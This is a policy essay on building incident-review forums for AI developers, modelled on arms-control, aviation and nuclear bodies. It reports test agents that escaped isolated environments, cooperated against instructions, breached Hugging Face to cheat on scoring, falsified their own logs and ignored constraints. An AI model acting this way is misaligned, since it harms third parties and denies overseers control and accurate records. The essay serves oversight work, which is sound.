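All six forums include the United States, and five paired it with Moscow. They borrowed from one another, and the same agencies often prepared the delegations, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. Researchers also know most about forums that lasted long enough to leave records and former participants willing to talk. If rivals who never managed to set up a forum wanted the same privacy and regular meetings, studying only the forums that lasted would make those features look more effective than they are.

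Better political relations are the main rival explanation. When relations improve, two governments can both sign an agreement and behave better, and the forum gets credit for both. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts see the INF Treaty and START as results of the change in US–Soviet relations, since the change came first. The record of the Standing Consultative Commission also fits this explanation. Its rules were much the same in 1985 as in 1975, so its design cannot explain why it settled far fewer disputes in the later period, when relations were bad.

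The naval reviews are harder to explain by good relations alone. In 1983, one of the worst years of the late Cold War, Soviet officers stopped harassing the search for the Korean airliner after the Americans complained through the agreement's channel. This is only one incident, and most of the account comes from American participants, but it suggests that a narrow, professional forum can sometimes change conduct during a crisis.

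A larger set of cases gives some support to the idea that institutions matter. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied how long peace lasted after wars, controlling for how decisive the victory was, the war's toll, the relative strength of the two sides and other conditions that might have made peace likely anyway. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace, and joint commissions for resolving disputes were among the measures that had an effect. But former enemies often set up a commission alongside demilitarised zones, peacekeepers or outside guarantees, so the commission's own contribution is hard to isolate. They were also trying to stop a war from restarting, so the result may not hold for rivals who have never fought and are arguing about a radar or a test flight.

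## What do AI developers report about incidents today?

Unlike the governments in the arms-control cases, AI developers have no standing forum for reviewing incidents. Six large companies can exchange safety information privately, and some governments require developers to report serious incidents, but no law or published agreement requires developers to meet regularly to explain incidents to one another.

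The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the non-profit that these companies support, separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange, generally voluntary, in which companies and others pass on what they have learned before anything goes wrong.
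- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Information usually flows only from the company to the authority.
- **Incident response** is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the affected developer leads.

None of these is joint review, in which several companies examine an incident afterwards and question the company responsible. Sharing comes closest, but a company can share a finding without answering questions about how it was discovered.

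### What companies tell one another

The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed them for a subcommittee hearing that June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information that members can share:

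- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that someone could exploit in a model, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind an attempt and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

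Members and their lawyers spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections. Competitors who exchange information in private can face antitrust problems, and they want to protect trade secrets. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. Presumably a company could not use a rival's disclosure to criticise it in public or improve a competing product.

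Outsiders know little about how members use the agreement. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the details of its implementation and use "unclear". In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. It did not say how many exchanges had taken place or describe any particular case.

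The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Outsiders can't check whether members have to share anything or what happens if one breaks the terms. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, so a member can probably decline to share information. The Standing Consultative Commission was also secretive, but either side could use it to ask about the other's conduct. Nothing the Forum has published gives members that right.

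The categories also cover flaws, attackers and capabilities rather than incidents themselves. A company whose AI system broke into another firm's network could probably report this as a capability of concern, but it could describe the capability in general terms and leave out its own mistakes.

Several important companies are outside the agreement. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, systematically shared such information with others. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers. Other organisations want broader sharing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes one such proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange.

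### What companies must tell governments

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act does not set reporting deadlines in days, but companies can show that they are complying with it by signing a code of practice that does.

| | Who receives the report | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
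| **EU AI Act** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| **EU code of practice** | The same authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| **California's SB 53** (as passed in 2025) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
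| **New York's RAISE Act** (in force from January 2027) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, an incident report under the EU code must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and any corrections. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. They must keep the records for at least five years.

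None of these laws requires developers to examine an incident together. SB 53 comes closest by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of reports every year from 2027. Developers could learn from the summary but could not question the company involved.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that California officials did not think OpenAI had to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face that July. That reading is plausible because the state's SB 53 defines a reportable incident mainly by death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

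GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones, and that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but the concern about volume is serious. Writing in the newsletter *AI* in September, Parekh (2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

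Even so, the breach of Hugging Face is a strong argument against leaving the reporting of near misses entirely to the companies. A rule could cover a small class of near misses, such as cases where a system gets out of its test environment, without requiring a report on every odd result. The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause. The EU code partly addresses this by allowing staged reports, so a developer can send what it knows first and explain the rest later.

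Matias and Zhang (2026) raise a different objection in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that rules aimed at the largest developers miss much of the danger, and cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal used such a worm, there might be no large developer with a duty to report it.

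Chinese developers report to their government under different rules. A 2023 regulation requires generative AI providers to remove unlawful content, correct their models and tell the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this rule is not directly about catastrophic risks. Z.ai, a Chinese company, told the institute that it also had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular dangers.

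Some American companies have also promised to share certain information about their models. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection, and Google DeepMind aims to share information about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Both promises concern what a model could do, so an incident would not necessarily lead to a report.

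### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that use tools to complete tasks in a series of steps. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

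OpenAI gives most of the dates in a technical report it published on 26 August. The company had an interest in how the story came across, but its report includes warnings that its staff missed.

| | Agents' shared message board | Takeover of an internal software server | Breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happened** | From 12 May | 26 June to 4 July | 11 to 13 July |
| **OpenAI noticed** | 26 May, by one team | 5 July | 20 July |
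| **Told those affected** | No outside company directly affected | 6 July, to the server software's maker | 20 July |
| **Made public** | 5 August | In detail on 26 August | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the breach. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages through the server, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

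The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. But the incident-response leaders did not realize that the agents had been working together. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

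JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within about a day. Security researchers have long-established practices for reporting such flaws, and OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to send, but they had no comparable routine for agents that had started to cooperate against instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

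Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

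The two companies discovered the connection because agents in later tests attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used to store material. The two companies compared records and concluded on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident.

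OpenAI and Hugging Face published the connection together on 21 July, and Hugging Face followed with a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI had told Hugging Face the day before the joint publication, on the same day it understood what had happened. California's 15-day limit, had it applied, would have run until 4 August. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

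The exchange of 20 July resembled a naval incident review, in which each side brings its own record of an encounter. The companies had held matching evidence for several days, and they put it together in less than a day once someone asked the right question. But they did so only because OpenAI happened to find the credentials. The companies had no regular meeting coming up where either would have had to describe what it had seen.

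OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents and attempts to get past another company's security. It will also set out who can stop a test and who arranges to notify affected companies. These changes address the failures of May and June fairly directly, though OpenAI itself will judge whether they work.

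### Who examined the breach?

OpenAI brought in outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help with its own investigation. It also brought in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, who produced a separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report working at OpenAI's premises for six days and taking no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done and reasoned.

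The three researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to the researchers, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others cheat.

The investigation also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers assessed. The changes were small and were meant to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than human investigators. Still, a review forum for AI incidents could not assume that a company's logs were accurate, even if the company provided them honestly.

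OpenAI had considerable control over the terms. It asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and his co-authors state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they mark.

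These limits matter because the most useful questions for other developers are about what happened earlier, such as why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the team that noticed the message board in May did not alert the people in charge. The public has only OpenAI's brief answers to these questions. A government in the Standing Consultative Commission could also withhold information, but it could not stop the other side from asking about an earlier period.

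METR has called for fuller independent investigations. These would examine whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower investigation first to establish the basic facts.

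The two August reports gave other developers a great deal to study, but a meeting would also have let engineers from Anthropic or Google ask OpenAI's staff what they had tried and why it failed. Because these engineers run similar tests, they might know better than outsiders which answers to doubt. But they also work for competitors, so OpenAI might have told them less than it told METR and Redwood.

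### Could companies have found the other incidents sooner?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other organisations to check their own tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then described an evaluation in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had created fake identities and attempted actions associated with cyberattacks, partly because of the institute's own test settings.

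Meta later disclosed that a configuration error in an external test had given one of its systems unintended internet access, according to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*. In both the Meta and Anthropic cases, a model reached the internet when it should not have been able to because people had set up a test incorrectly.

A shared review might have exposed this pattern earlier, though this is an inference from the dates that none of the companies has confirmed. On 26 May, OpenAI's team saw that a model had gained internet access without permission during a test. If developers had been meeting every month and had agreed to report such cases, OpenAI could have described it in June. Anthropic would then have had a reason to search its records several weeks before it did, and Meta might have checked how outside testers were configuring its tests. Reviewers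 could also have asked whether companies with similar failures were using the same contractor or software, which is hard for one company to discover alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a meeting would have gone so well. The people at OpenAI who would probably have attended did not yet understand what their colleagues had seen, and a company can report to a forum only what its staff have recognised and passed on. Public disclosure also worked quickly once it happened, since Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. A private discussion might have put less pressure on companies to search thoroughly.

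The argument for a shared review is therefore strongest for early and ambiguous signs, which a company would be reluctant to announce. A single agent reaching the internet in May looked minor and might have remained so, but similar accounts from three companies in the same month would have been harder to dismiss.

The public currently learns about such events late and receives incomplete information. The first known post on the OpenAI agents' message board dates from 12 May, and OpenAI first disclosed the board 85 days later, at a security conference. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* covers 59 public incidents, compiled by the company Manifold Security, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root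 cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version.

Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from attention to the problem. Its figures cover only incidents that someone eventually disclosed, so they may understate how long companies usually take. Still, they suggest that even a developer who read every public account often could not tell whether its own systems had the same fault.

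In September, OpenAI announced a new procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and disclosed six more cases. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed the procedure but noted that it remained "internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides which cases to publish and when it has explained them well enough.

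## What would a review forum among AI developers look like?

The most concrete alternative to leaving such decisions to each developer came from companies that mainly sell chips, security and business software. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia launched in July, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The exchange would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and look for common causes.

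### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft with other alliance members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face knew the subject first-hand as a recent victim, and CrowdStrike as one of OpenAI's investigators.

The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report:

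- An AI system gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company could not leave out a case because it had believed the test was a simulation. This rule would have covered Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

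Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give the timetable:

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send the Exchange a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
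| 90 days | Report on progress in fixing the problem |

Members would also have to keep nine categories of evidence, including prompts, the agent's permissions, its use of tools and any human approvals. At present outsiders rarely see such details. IT Brew reports that in the public incidents Manifold Security examined, companies had not fully revealed 92 per cent of the core details about an agent's setup. But TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, an article in a company newsletter, warns that if an event leaves none of the listed evidence, the Exchange may never recognise it as an incident. That could easily happen at a small company that keeps poor logs.

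The Exchange's analysts would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend ways to prevent them. They could examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the people monitoring it and outside suppliers. They might also publish tests and detection rules. The Linux Foundation's description includes collaborative analysis but no regular meeting where members could question the company responsible for an incident. Without such meetings, the Exchange would be closer to an incident database with analysts than to a standing review forum.

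The timetable works only if someone triggers it. On 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent on the internet without permission. A deadline four business days later would have fallen on 1 June, almost six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. But no outside company was directly affected in May, so the case would have reached the Exchange only if it counted as one of the "certain near misses". How the members define that phrase may matter more than the deadlines.

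A second case shows how notifying victims can go wrong. In June an OpenAI agent got into files on an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI identified the intrusion in August, while searching old records, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an e-mail to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledging that the company should have been much faster. He said OpenAI contacts an affected organisation once it is confident about what happened, and that some recipients want a thorough analysis while others want to know immediately. A forum could satisfy both groups by requiring a short warning when staff have a credible suspicion and a fuller account later. It would also need a list of named contacts, because a notice sent to a public mailbox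 can fail to reach the right people, as the Norwegian rocket notice did in 1995 when it went to the wrong office.

The Exchange was still only a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have announced an adopted version since. Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, on 2 September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. Microsoft, Mistral and more than a hundred other organisations belong to the alliance, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

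### What the largest developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He wanted an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, to test powerful models before release. Industry would fund it and the government would oversee it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan lost its government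 role when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

The Authority's plans include writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and deciding who is qualified to audit them. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the plan, adds that the working group had not settled who could join or whether the Authority would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

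A review needs both the developer whose model caused the incident and the organisation it harmed, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found when they compared records in July. The planned Exchange includes security companies and a recent victim, but not the two developers whose models broke into other organisations this summer. The planned Authority includes those developers, but nobody has described a role in it for the organisations their systems might harm.

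Other proposals would collect reports from outsiders. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system that helps independent researchers report a flaw to the right people with the right information. Many risks appear only after people start using a model, so Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a system for reporting harmful events, based on those used in healthcare and transport. Either system could supply a review forum with cases that a developer had missed or chosen not to disclose.

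### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

The Exchange is modeled on American aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency with no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a database, and they issue hazard warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not after an accident or a crime. NASA has never exposed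 a reporter's identity, according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*.

Reporting to the system is voluntary, so analysts cannot tell from the number of reports how often something happens. Once they have removed the names, they also cannot easily go back with further questions.

Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A pilot's report is one among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a rival could often guess who had sent an anonymous report. Nvidia's Justin Boitano, explaining the Exchange to Axios, compared the software that records an agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. In American aviation, however, investigators use flight recorders after accidents, while NASA relies mainly on voluntary reports. The Exchange would ask for both candid reports and detailed recordings, and companies would most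 fear handing over the recordings.

The American nuclear industry also learned from a failure to share a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and the crew misread what was happening, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The crew there had not heard about Davis-Besse and made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

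In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes staff from other companies to each plant to watch crews at work and grade the plant. Chief executives hear the grades together in private, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Regulators also became stricter after the accident, so the decline wasn't entirely due to the institute.

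Peer review missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The institute's findings are also largely secret. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold some of the institute's reports from a public-interest group.

Researchers who compare incident-reporting systems look at seven features, which bring out how the three arrangements differ:

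| | Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Aviation reporting system | Nuclear institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Find recurring failures and recommend controls | Find hazards and warn others | Raise standards at every plant |
| **Who reports to whom** | Members to a neutral exchange | Individuals to NASA | Plants to the institute, which also sends reviewers |
| **Type of incident** | Security incidents involving AI | Unsafe situations in aviation | Any aspect of running a plant |
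| **Harm required** | None, for certain near misses | None | None |
| **Enforcement** | Duty of members, who join voluntarily | Voluntary | Pressure from peers and the insurer |
| **Anonymity** | Confidential first report, then a public one | Analysts remove names | Members know one another's results; the public does not |
| **What follows** | Analysis, recommendations and a progress update | Warnings and a searchable database | Grades and further visits |

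Because there are so few frontier developers, a forum could borrow more from the nuclear institute than the draft does. Engineers will guess one another's identity anyway, so they may as well meet and ask questions. But AI developers compete directly, whereas the power companies of 1979 mostly served separate regions and seldom competed for customers. The developers would therefore need neutral staff to act as intermediaries and handle the most sensitive evidence.

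### Judging conduct without a treaty

At a naval review, an officer could cite a rule against aiming weapons at the other side's ships. An Anthropic engineer questioning OpenAI about a failed test would have no such rule to cite, because the companies have never agreed on how to run tests. A forum can meet without agreed rules, as American and Chinese officers did for sixteen years without bilateral rules on encounters. But its members may struggle to say what anyone did wrong.

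Some recent documents could serve as a common text. In October three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they include watching for unexpected activity, stopping it, and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. The six companies that signed a safety accord with President Trump in September have promised to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In November the French presidency announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were signing a text that supports better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the announcement set no timetable or penalties.

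The ten practices look like the best starting point because they deal with the conduct a forum would review. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, its agents got out again the next day. Under the practices, other developers could ask OpenAI how it had confirmed that the agents were contained before it restarted.

OpenAI could reply that it had checked the route it knew about. The phrase is vague, as "tested in an ABM mode" was in 1972, and companies could write an implementing understanding to define it more precisely. They might agree that engineers from outside the testing team must first spend a day trying to get out. They would also need common terms. Participants at a US government workshop of more than 400 people in May asked for shared report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

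### Competition law and lawsuits

Competition authorities worry when rivals meet in private. Engineers explaining an incident might reveal when a model will be released, who is buying it or how much computing power it needs. Competitors could use these details to coordinate their plans.

Meetings could follow a published agenda, with a competition lawyer present to stop any discussion of prices, customers or release dates. The forum should also avoid joint decisions about whether to delay a model. Altman has spoken of companies coordinating so they have time to work safely, but an agreement among rivals to hold back products raises much harder legal questions than a discussion of a badly configured test. Reviewers could publish a technical finding and let each company decide alone how to respond.

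Legislators could also help by giving developers antitrust protection when they share incident reports. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust liability for exchanging information about cyber threats, originally for ten years. It is unclear whether an account of an agent misbehaving in a test is covered, so a new law would need to include such accounts explicitly.

Lawsuits are probably a greater deterrent. The Exchange's draft leaves regulators and victims with their existing legal rights, and TinyFish notes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member preserved for the Exchange. A company that investigated and documented an incident thoroughly might therefore give its opponents better evidence than a careless rival would. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" over the lack of legal protection. But OpenAI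 and Anthropic, which may have the most to report, are not in the alliance.

Full immunity would be unfair to victims. Someone whose medical records were copied by an agent should be able to learn what happened and seek compensation. A law could protect only what companies write or say for the forum and leave the original logs available to courts. Companies could then speculate about their mistakes in a meeting without that speculation being used against them in court, and victims would be no worse off than without a forum.

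Regulators might still insist on seeing more. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, claims that the Federal Trade Commission planned to compel testimony from METR, whose researchers examined the Hugging Face breach, as part of a wider investigation of AI companies. If that is correct, an outside reviewer cannot promise a developer complete secrecy, and the forum's founders should settle how it will deal with regulators before it takes its first case.

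### Trade secrets and stolen reports

An agent's full record may show how a company instructs its models, what its unreleased models can do and which weaknesses its staff have not fixed. A competitor might also use long records of the agent's reasoning to train its own models. Developers would therefore have good reason to send the forum a summary with little detail, which may leave out the cause of the incident.

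The forum's neutral staff could read the full record under strict terms, as the METR and Redwood Research team did at OpenAI, while other developers received only what they needed to check their own systems. The forum could usually warn developers that a particular contractor's network was open to the internet without revealing how a rival trained its model. The neutral staff would need the skill to recognise what matters, and people with that skill are expensive to hire and often work for the developers.

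Someone could also steal the reports. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want a collection of methods that agents have used to escape from tests. Software companies reduce this risk by fixing a flaw before publishing it, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent's misuse of access may leave "no patch to issue". The method could remain dangerous long after the company had reported it.

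The safest arrangement is for each company to keep its own logs instead of adding them to a shared collection. The company could give the neutral staff a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. Reviewers could then inspect the originals on the company's premises and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited them since the company reported the incident. The fingerprint would not reveal earlier changes, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records during the July tests. The logs should therefore come from monitoring software that the agents cannot access.

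### Free riders and insiders

A developer could join the forum and read everyone else's reports without submitting any of its own. This would be hard to notice, because a company with no reports might have avoided incidents through care or luck, or might be withholding them. Publishing the number of reports from each company would make the problem worse, because the developer with the best monitoring would report the most incidents and so look the most dangerous.

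Members could instead have a named executive declare in writing every month that the company had found no reportable incidents or had reported all those it found. An executive will be more reluctant to sign a false statement than to let a deadline pass. The neutral staff could compare the declarations with reports from victims and outside researchers. If a member had concealed an incident, the staff could suspend its access to other companies' cases.

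A review forum would have little influence over an AI developer that never joins. The nuclear industry could use its insurer to press companies to join, and governments or large customers could similarly require membership before they buy a model. That would be a strong incentive, but it would also make it more important to decide fairly who may join.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, CNA reports. AI Central similarly argues that only smaller competitors would bear the full cost of rules based on what the largest companies already do. Both have a point about a body that decides which models need testing and who may audit them, since its founders could set requirements that suit themselves. The argument is weaker for an incident review, because reporting a break-in costs much less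 than running an audit department. This is a good reason to keep the forum separate from any standards authority and open to every developer that accepts its rules.

Critics also fear that a private forum would mainly protect its members' reputations. According to 李, a person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern, and doubted that such bodies solve the problem. The nuclear institute's secrecy shows that outsiders can lose access to information even when an industry takes the work seriously.

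Developers should therefore not control the forum alone. Independent researchers and representatives of affected organisations could sit on its board, and government observers could attend its meetings. The draft's 30-day public report is better than anything the nuclear institute offers, although its exception for legal and security reasons is broad. A fixed date for publishing a fuller account, perhaps a year after a case closes, would limit how long a company could rely on that exception. Members would still have to make the same reports to governments, so a company could not use the forum to avoid telling the authorities.

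### A near miss, step by step

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, belong to a forum built on these choices. It meets every month and uses the ten US practices as its common text. Its members have agreed to report every case in which an agent reaches an outside system from a test that was supposed to be isolated, even if the access has no consequences.

On a Monday, one of A's agents is taking a hacking test on a network that a contractor has set up. The network is supposed to be sealed, but the agent finds a way onto the internet and comes across the login page of a real shipping company. It tries two common passwords, fails and returns to its task. Monitoring software raises an alert nine hours later. The incident is reportable under the forum's rule, but it might not be under the Exchange's draft, because the agent didn't get into any company system and stopped before its operator suspected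 anything.

A's engineers stop the test, save the logs and send the forum a digital fingerprint of the logs. They also call the shipping company's security contact that evening. They don't yet know how the agent got out, and they say so. On Friday, the fourth business day after the alert, A sends its first confidential report, which describes the network, the contractor and the agent's actions but leaves the cause blank.

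The forum's staff compare the report with earlier ones. Three weeks earlier, B had reported unexplained internet traffic during a test on the same contractor's network and treated it as a minor fault. Neither report means much alone. Without naming A or B, the staff warn all members to check any tests they run with this contractor. C searches its records and finds that two of its own agents had also reached the internet. It stops its tests and reports what it found.

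By the next meeting, A has traced the fault to a setting that the contractor copied from one customer's network to another. Engineers from the three developers and the contractor attend, along with a competition lawyer. B's engineer asks why A's alert took nine hours, and A admits that its software checks outgoing traffic only twice a day. C asks to see the prompts A gave the agent. A refuses because the prompts would reveal how it trains its models, but it lets the neutral staff read them. The staff find no instruction to look for a way out.

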